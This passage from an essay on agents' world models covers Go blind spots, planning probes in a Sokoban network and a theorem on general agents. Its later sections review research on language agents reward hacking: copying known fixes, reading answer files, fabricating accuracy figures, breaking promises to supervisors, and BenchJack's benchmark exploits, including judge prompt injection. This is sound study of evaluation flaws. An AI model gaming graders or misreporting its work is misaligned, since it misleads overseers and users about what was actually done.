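Self-play can further hide the error because the opponent shares it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied programs trained by self-play on Connect Four and Chomp, for which exact solutions are available. In some positions, the player to move would have lost against correct play but won because the opponent failed to exploit its advantage. The training procedure then recorded the losing position as a good one. The same could happen in self-play between two copies of KataGo if both rate a doomed ring as safe.

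Training on human games does not solve the problem. The purely convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested learned from a million games by strong human players and was still vulnerable to rings. Large rings are rare in human games too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a program built to solve life-and-death problems misjudged rare patterns.

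KataGo's record is therefore good evidence of how it judges the kinds of position common in its training games, but very weak evidence of how it judges kinds that almost never came up in training. A theorem on when success requires a world model makes a similar allowance for rare events. The losses are also limited evidence, because a program that misjudges rings may still judge ordinary groups by the features that keep them alive.

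## A Sokoban player that plans, and a theorem on when success requires a world model

KataGo's losses show that an agent can usually win and still have serious weaknesses. But an agent trained only to succeed may learn to work out what its moves will lead to. The best evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a careless move can make the level impossible to finish.

### A game that punishes careless moves

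A Sokoban level is a small warehouse seen from above. The player walks around walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, but the player can't pull it back. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid. Its training was model-free, meaning it learned by trial and error from reward alone, over 250 million moves, and had no built-in component for predicting what a move would do. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these memories three times before each move.

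Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced networks of this type in 2019, and the networks' behavior already suggested planning. They did better at Sokoban than MuZero, which plans explicitly with a learned model, and they improved when given extra time to compute. But a large set of rules of thumb might produce the same results. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts accordingly. They looked inside the network to check whether it did this.

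### Reading the agent's intended moves

The researchers asked two questions about every square on the board. Will the agent step onto this square later in the level, and if so, from which direction? Will it push a box off this square, and if so, which way? Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level was over.

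They then trained probes to predict the answers from the 32 numbers that a layer stored for the square. A probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, but these probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they could compute little on their own. Similar probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did far worse. Information about the agent's future moves was therefore much easier to read from the network's memory than from the board.

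When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had a gap. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets over successive updates, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network first marked a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that was possible. In others, it switched a box to a different target.

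In another experiment, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The board didn't change during the wait, so the agent got no new information about the level, yet the probes predicted its later moves more accurately with further updates. Waiting also helped the agent solve more levels, which suggests that the network was improving its route and not just settling on one. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as the readable plans. A rule that only reacts to a cue on the screen would not benefit from the extra time.

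The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of selected examples. In some impressive ones, though, the network still formed plans in levels with more boxes and targets than its training levels had, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

### Changing the plan

A network might still represent its future moves without using that information to choose them. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the representation.

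They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to reach the boxes or for it to push one of the boxes to a target. They rotated and mirrored 25 designs of each kind to make 200 levels. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the numbers that a probe reads as "never" to the agent's memory of each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the numbers for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of about the same size with random numbers.

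| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's numbers | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe's numbers | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random numbers almost never worked. For the agent's own route, success varied greatly between sets of random numbers, so some sets must have worked fairly often. Perhaps almost any disturbance to the memory of the short route can make the agent avoid it. Even so, the probe's numbers worked far more reliably.

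This is stronger evidence than a score, because an agent could solve most levels either by planning or by following good rules of thumb. But if the agent followed rules of thumb and the readable plan were a by-product, changing the plan should either do nothing or make the play clumsy. It would be a strange coincidence if the agent then finished the puzzle by the longer route the researchers had chosen, especially since they had marked only the beginning of that route and the agent filled in the rest.

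It is therefore reasonable to say that this agent pushes a box a certain way because it represents where the box will go. To fully meet Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, an experimenter would also have to change the agent's goals, for example by making one target worthless, and see whether its plans change before any further training. The result also comes from one network and one puzzle. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

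### Success at many goals

The Sokoban network learned to represent what its actions lead to, but the Pong players that follow the opponent's paddle show that an agent can succeed without doing so. These cases leave open whether some kinds of success require a world model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem on when success requires a world model. It concerns goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal along with their observations and choose actions to suit it, so the same agent can pursue many goals. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several simple goals in a fixed order, and the number of steps is its depth, *n*. Goals can also offer a choice. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair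 a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate, *d*, is the largest proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible agent's on any goal up to depth *n*. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Now let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

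√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

The observer can do this for every action and every pair of states, and all these probabilities together make up a world model.

Suppose that *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1. At depth 3 the bound is about 0.53, which is uninformative because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of *P*. The bound falls to about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can also compensate for a high failure rate, since even an agent that achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has a bound of about 0.07 at depth 1,001.

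### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals that can't both come true. For example, a robot might have to throw a ball at a basket ten times, fetching it after each throw. Before it starts, it must commit to getting either at most *r* throws in or more than *r*, and its first action shows which it chose.

If each throw has a 30% chance of going in, the probability of three or more successes is about 62%, and the probability of four or more is about 35%. A robot that makes the best choices will therefore pick "more than *r*" when *r* is 0, 1 or 2, and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 3. An observer who sees the switch at 3 can conclude, without seeing any throws, that the chance of success on each throw is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More throws would narrow this range.

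An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late when the two options are almost equally likely, but it can't be far off. If it bet on at most two successes, it would achieve its goal about 38% of the time instead of 62%, a larger shortfall than a failure rate of 0.1 allows.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state, and always responds to the same history and goal in the same way. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned or what it is made of.

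Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth they tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent mastered deeper goals.

### Agents that look one step ahead

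The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent is optimal for every goal it can achieve immediately after its first action, its policy may place no limit on any transition probability.

Suppose two buttons might open a door. An agent that wants the door open at the next step needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It will press the same one whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. To decide whether to spend its next hundred moves on that door, however, it would need to know the chances themselves.

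The myopic result also corrects an older idea. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem actually shows that a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. That rule might be to do the same thing in every state, so it need not be a model of the system.

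### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" will always do at least half as well as the best possible robot, so an observer may learn nothing from choices at that level of performance. When the failure rate is below one half, the observer can still estimate the probabilities, but less precisely. With *P* at 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 101 rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

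As Cifuentes points out, the extension to hidden states is odd because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, which would seem to leave the agent no way to learn how its environment works. The explanation is that the goals in the proof require very little skill. They have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take the right action in the right state as many times as it needs to. Its only real decision is the bet it makes at the start. A blindfolded person could do as well by correctly guessing how often a certain switch would turn on the light, then wandering around the room pressing things.

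Such an agent can also achieve a goal without realizing it, because the goals concern the true states, not its observations. If they concerned only its observations, the agent might not need to know the transitions. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slowness might make the result false. The extension therefore shows that a successful agent has information about the odds, but not that it can tell when those odds apply.

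*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to addressing beliefs about the present situation. It assumes only that the agent makes good bets on average. Suppose that two corridors look identical, but the way ahead leads to a charger 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both corridors has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets on average when it could win 90% of them. An agent that wins much more than half must have something in its memory that tells the corridors apart. Engineers already knew that the "belief state" of reinforcement learning was enough for good decisions, and Nayebi proves that something like it is necessary.

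A single bet doesn't reveal how confident the agent is, because it will bet the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the agent's probability by repeatedly offering it a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds. The agent switches to the lottery at odds roughly equal to that probability.

An agent can tell two situations apart without knowing how either works. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if two environments require different actions at the same spot, an agent that isn't told which one it is in must distinguish them in its memory there. But they stress that this doesn't provide a model of the transitions. A robot could just remember that it is in the building where it should turn left. To recover a model, they must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action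 would serve a range of further goals.

### Specialists and rare events

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not cover an agent that plays a single game, however well it plays. The Sokoban agent, like the Pong players, has only one goal, so the only evidence that it has an inner model comes from the probes and edits.

A specialist's policy does carry some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that the best policy for a single reward carries a fixed amount, equal to the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits, or two bits per state, just enough to identify the best action in each. The transition probabilities could still take infinitely many values.

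An agent that is neither a specialist nor fully general would be expected to model part of its environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows in a related theorem that an agent that performs well on tasks involving a limited set of actions must encode an accurate model of what those actions do, but the theorem implies nothing about the rest of the environment. Nayebi likewise notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

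Even a general agent may misjudge rare events. Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound on the error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the accident's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating the accident as impossible, or as several times more likely than it is. This could leave it with a blind spot like that of the Go program that beats champions but loses to a simple plan.

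It is also hard to know whether a real agent meets the theorem's conditions. The proof uses goals that require the agent to return to the same state and repeat the same action dozens or hundreds of times, so a good record on ordinary tasks doesn't establish a low failure rate on these goals.

### Information that the agent may not use

The term "world model" makes the theorem sound closer to a claim about belief than it is. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term remains ambiguous and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

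Suppose an engineer who knows all the transition probabilities works out the best action for every goal in the proof and writes the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table will choose perfectly, and an observer can recover the probabilities from its choices, but the agent never predicts anything. Its success depends on the engineer's beliefs, much as Clever Hans's answers depended on his questioner's.

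The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that a truly general agent of realistic size could not store a separate answer for each in a table. It would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, which is a good reason to expect real general agents to use something like a model. But this argument isn't part of the theorem, whose proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, and a table for those would be far smaller.

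Richens and colleagues offer a more direct way to learn the agent's own view of the world. They assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in reality. The proof then works as before, but the observer recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. If the ball goes in 30% of the time but the chance is 60% in the robot's model, the robot will switch its bet at 6 instead of 3, and the observer will learn that it expects about 60%.

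This makes what the observer recovers much more like a belief, because it can be false and still explain what the agent does. The answer also assumes less than older theorems that derive beliefs from choices, such as the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which require the agent to be strictly rational. But it still assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which a skeptic doubts. It therefore shows how to find out what an agent believes about its environment only if the agent has such beliefs.

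An observer could partly test this assumption by recovering a model from the agent's choices about one set of goals and using it to predict the agent's choices about a very different set. If the predictions succeeded, including those based on the agent's mistakes, a table of separate answers would be a poor explanation of its choices. Bennett set a similar requirement for attributing beliefs to animals.

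Looking inside the agent is another way to close the gap. Richens and colleagues warn that a probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the probe. They also think that relying on an agent to act sensibly after an edit risks circular reasoning, because only an agent that already had a causal model would do so. The first worry is less serious for the Sokoban network, because its probes were simple and did much better than probes given the board. The second doesn't seem to apply, because Bush and colleagues counted how often the agent acted sensibly after their edits rather than assuming that it would.

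### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin had earlier argued that reinforcement learning is the kind of training that gives a system goals, unlike the training behind image classifiers and spam filters, which learn to reproduce correct answers. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) then distinguishes forms of agency by whether a system uses a model. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

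On this view, the Pong players could be agents without having reasons for what they do. KataGo is a clear candidate for acting for reasons when it uses search, because the rules of Go serve as its model. Its misjudgment of rings doesn't count against this, since people also act for reasons that turn out to be bad.

The Sokoban agent is harder to classify. It has no separate model and no search procedure that anyone designed, and if Bush and colleagues are right, it searches backward from the targets as well as forward from the boxes. The fact that training produced the search, rather than an engineer, is not a good reason to deny that the agent reasons. It matters more whether the agent chooses a route because it has predicted that the route will work. The edits show that the chosen route guides its moves, but not that a prediction led to the choice. A good test would be to edit the network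 so that it represents a wall where there is none, and see whether it plans a way around it.

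## Language agents that pass the test without doing the task

A Sokoban player solves a level only by getting every box onto a target, so it can't succeed at the game without doing the task. Language agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, mostly do work that is harder to score. Someone who reports a bug wants a program that works, but a grading program usually checks only whether the repaired code passes certain tests. Agents have found many ways to pass without doing the work. Some of these are hard to explain unless the agent represents how the grading works, which would be evidence of a belief about the grading rather than about the task.

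### How an agent benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare models. For each task, the agent receives written instructions and a workspace, a closed-off computer environment with files and tools. It works until it finishes or runs out of time, and a grading program then scores its work. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of a reported problem. It submits a change to the code, which the grading program applies before running a set of tests.

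The agent's task is to solve the reported problem, but its score depends on the tests. A weak test may accept a wrong fix, the workspace may contain the answer, or the agent may be able to change something that determines its score. The evaluator then has a similar fault to the one in the boat race, because it can reward an agent that hasn't done the task.

Finding an existing answer seems to be common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had another model review the attempts, and that model judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A copied repair is poor evidence that the agent understood the bug, even though it works and might satisfy the person who reported the bug.

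### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores agents. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw that Wang and colleagues identified from past incidents. Finally, it builds an exploit using only the information and actions an agent would have in a real test, and runs the benchmark to confirm the score.

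Five of the eight kinds involve poor separation between the agent and the evaluator. The two may share an environment, the agent may be able to reach the answers, or it may have permissions it doesn't need. The evaluator may run code that the agent supplied, or rely on results that the agent could have changed. The other three kinds involve the scoring. A language model used as a judge may follow instructions hidden in an answer, a program that compares text may accept too loose a match, and the scoring rules may have gaps.

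BenchJack found 219 separate flaws in ten benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, desktop software and other computer work. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The exception, AgentBench, mixes very different tasks, and the exploit worked on only some of them. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark, and one that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score.

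Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had sounder design features, such as strong separation between agent and evaluator. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Patches did little for benchmarks with riskier designs, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process.

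The zero for WebArena and OSWorld means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. A better auditor might still find some, as retrained attackers did against KataGo.

BenchJack's designers told it to look for exploits, so its results show what is possible, not what ordinary agents do. But ordinary models do sometimes use exploits. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying repairs from the project's recorded history. Nobody could have detected this from the score alone, so researchers have to record agents' actions as well as their scores to find out how often this happens.

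### Shortcuts when honest work is possible

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as preparing data, tracing a fault through log files and making a program faster. Every task had an honest solution. A grading program outside the workspace recomputed the right answer, and a separate set of rules searched the record of the agent's commands and files for exploits. A run could therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It came across a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied the correct answer from it without searching the log.

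The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1-Zero. V3 learned its final behavior mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The gap between them is too large to be chance (the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero), and it appeared in all four families of tasks.

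Reinforcement learning that scores only the result strengthens a trick as much as a sound method, so we would expect a gap in this direction. But Thaman points out that the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the base training. V3's training examples may have taught it honest habits that R1-Zero had no chance to learn. The Claude models with no exploits had also been through reinforcement learning, as part of a broader training process, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce exploits.

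Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 commands or other tool uses instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for every model. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, but these increases are too small to be reliable on their own. In jobs that chained several steps, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first that agents couldn't check themselves.

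Blocking the shortcuts reduced exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the agents that took shortcuts could apparently do the work without them. Language agents that take shortcuts therefore don't always lack the ability to do the task, unlike the Pong players that lost track of the ball when the opponent disappeared.

### A shortcut in the data

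The exploits in Thaman's benchmark mostly involve files and grading programs, but *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data. Agents had to write programs that predict a value from 50 measurements. Each agent had training data and a public test set, and could check its score on the public set without limit. The researchers also kept a hidden test set with the shortcut removed.

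In one task, the data came from many sources, which one can think of as devices. The value to predict was

*y* = (a part that depends on the measurements) + *b* + noise,

where *b* is a fixed amount for each device that has nothing to do with the measurements. Suppose one device always reads 7 units too high. If it appears in both the training data and the public test set, a program can look up its past values and add the 7. In the hidden test set every device is new, so the lookup is useless and only the measurements help.

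In another task, the public test set contained near-copies of training examples, so a program could copy their answers. In the last task, a coin flip had decided each label, so no program can do better than 50% on new data, and an honest agent would report that there is no pattern to learn.

Two language models judged the submissions and on average classed 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with devices, 72.5% for the one with near-copies and 16.3% for the one with coin flips. Among the agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs.

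In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data and similar shortcuts. The rate fell only 6.2 points, from 60.2% without the rule to 54.0% with it. Much of the fall came from GPT-5.4, which dropped from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a separate comparison, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, and this made no difference.

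The 57.1% covers more than deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to count a submission as reward hacking if it did well on the public data and badly on the hidden data, even if the agent got there through ordinary optimization. In runs without the rule, the agent was asked only for the best score, and a lookup by device is a sensible method if the same devices will appear again. An agent that expected them to was mistaken about the task, and its program relied on a spurious cue, much as an image classifier might. The 54.0% is better evidence of something other than such a mistake, because the prompt in those runs warned against this.

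### One model, very different rates

The same model can look honest in one test and dishonest in another, so these percentages don't support a general ranking of the models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted chances to cheat, such as a hidden solution file or a bug in the game's code, in text-based games and had a program record every use of them. Four models were tested in both this study and BAITBENCH.

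| Model | Reward hacking in BAITBENCH | Hack rate in the text games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Sonnet hacked more than three times as often as Kimi in BAITBENCH but half as often in the games. Even within the games, a model's rate of one kind of hack poorly predicted its rate of another. GPT-5.4, for example, never read the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of its attempts.

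One reason is that the studies count different things. Prasad and colleagues judged the program an agent finally submitted, so an agent could try a shortcut, drop it and count as honest. Roth and colleagues counted a series of three games as hacked if the agent cheated in any of them, and opening the hidden file would have counted as cheating even if the agent was only looking around.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. An agent that followed the description would fail, so it could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those made from short programming puzzles.

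The effect of a prompt's wording on cheating varies widely. On another set of puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which 80% of attempts at a task involved reward hacking. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

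*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety. It avoided comparing numbers across papers when the procedures differed enough to change what the numbers measured, and it calculated no overall average. For the same reason, comparing GPT-5's 76% on the impossible SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5.4's 50.0% in BAITBENCH doesn't show that the later model is more honest.

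Comparisons within a single study are safer, but their results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for particular companies' models, and one with the opposite result.

### Knowing the score and knowing the task

An agent can game a test without misunderstanding the task. Suppose it submits the program that looks up each device's past values. It might believe that the program will score well on the public data but fail on new devices. Both beliefs would be true, but only the belief about the score would explain why it submitted the program.

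Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid, but their figures support a weaker claim. They had a language model look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking, and for six of the seven agents it found them in at least 88% of those runs. But an agent could show awareness just by describing the shortcut, perhaps with approval. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its own. "Frequently" therefore seems fair for Sonnet and wrong for DeepSeek. The paper's main text doesn't give this breakdown for the other agents.

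*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of hacking skills in which rules limited what models were allowed to do. Every model sometimes broke the rules. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed.

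An agent can represent the evaluator without thinking that it is cheating. A student may study only past exam papers because of a belief about the exam, and see nothing wrong with doing so. The doubts Sonnet expressed are evidence of a belief about whether the method was valid. To attribute a belief about the evaluator, we need evidence that the agent chose the method because it predicted what would score well.

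The agents in BAITBENCH changed their program, ran the evaluator, kept the change if the score improved and tried again. An agent can find a shortcut this way without predicting anything about the evaluator, as in model-free learning, so BAITBENCH is not the best test of whether agents make such predictions.

In one of Thaman's examples, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and made up plausible accuracy figures. The visible checks accepted the report, but a hidden check on other data exposed the fabrication. The agent was right about the program it had read but wrong about the evaluation as a whole, and this partly mistaken belief explains very well why it made up the figures.

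That explanation relies on the agent's written reasoning, in which it said what the checker would look for. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what caused its actions. A model trained on human writing can also describe a plan to cheat whether or not it is acting on one, which is the gaming problem again. A better test would be to change what the model believes about the evaluator and check whether its actions change.

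### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of the same version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, the researchers swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies couldn't learn how to act by imitating examples.

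Each copy then faced a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents made the grader favor finishing, and 9% of the time when they made the grader favor honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Switching from the honesty documents to the finishing documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early version.

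The opposing preferences are important because, when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in earlier trials, the models often inferred that other parties shared it. A model given the grader's preference might then follow it to please users. When the documents gave the grader and the leaders opposing preferences, a model could not follow both, and the late version mostly followed the grader.

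The researchers found a similar trend in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The results changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, so the trend can't be explained only by later versions being better at absorbing the documents.

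This is the strongest evidence so far that a language agent can act on a belief about its evaluator. It resembles the tests in which experimenters changed what an animal's action led to. A rat or a chick has to experience the change, and its habits can adjust during that experience. The o3 copies received no reward for keeping or breaking promises after reading the documents about the grader, so a habit that didn't depend on the grader should not have changed. But their behavior changed the first time they could use the new information.

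The evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. After this training, both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than before, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. Versions of o3 without safety training are also a poor guide to how often released models behave this way.

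The method can also help distinguish a habit of cheating from an interest in the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they cheated by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their documents to both. For one choice of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15, compared with 2 in the original. Kimi's cheating seems to have depended much less on a general picture of what graders reward. The documents may also have had less effect on Kimi because they were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company.

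### A faulty test and a teammate's example

When an agent can only cheat or fail, its choice is weak evidence of what it would prefer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents an alternative to both. They received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade them to write code that passed this test, but they could submit correct code that failed it, or report it.

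When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Only the teams had been told, in a single line, that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Vaid found that this line was the cause. When single agents received the line and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

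Copying can't explain this, because the agents had nothing to copy. Many more of them did what the evaluator would accept after learning about it from the line, which is consistent with calculating how to satisfy the evaluator. But they may have taken the line as a hint about what the people in charge really wanted, and so changed their beliefs about the task. The explicit ban on cheating makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

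When the record contained entries, each was labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Calculation and copying both predict this, since the entry showed that cheating works and gave the agent an example to follow. Rejected cheats better distinguish the two explanations, because the label should deter an agent that cheats in order to be accepted but need not deter one that copies its teammates. Most agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat.

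| What Vaid found | Calculation about the grader | Copying teammates |
|---|---|---|
| More cheating after the line about acceptance, with no teammate's work to see | Predicted | Not predicted |
| 94% cheat after seeing an accepted cheat | Predicted | Predicted |
| Most cheat after seeing a rejected cheat | Not predicted | Predicted |

Neither explanation covers every row, so the simplest conclusion is that both processes were at work. Agents also apparently copied a way of working, not just a teammate's code, because those that had picked up cheating went on to cheat in new tasks, where the old code would have been useless.

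Someone who thinks the agent was calculating could still explain the rejected cheats. An agent that could see the tests might have worked out that the code would pass and treated the label as a mistake. Or the example may have given it a new idea, which it expected to carry out better. It may also have concluded that nobody took the ban seriously.

A record that contained only honest reports, all labeled rejected, would better distinguish the two explanations. After reading such a record, an agent that copies its teammates should report the faulty test more often, while one that pursues acceptance should report it less often and might well cheat instead.

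### Models that weigh the cost

An agent that calculates should also respond to prices. Gerson and Aditya tested this in a short exploratory project where an agent played a large version of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. A win earned the agent 10 points, and a draw or a loss lost it 1. The agent could buy hints to help it win, or it could tamper with the game. The researchers varied the price of a hint and ran 20 games at each price.

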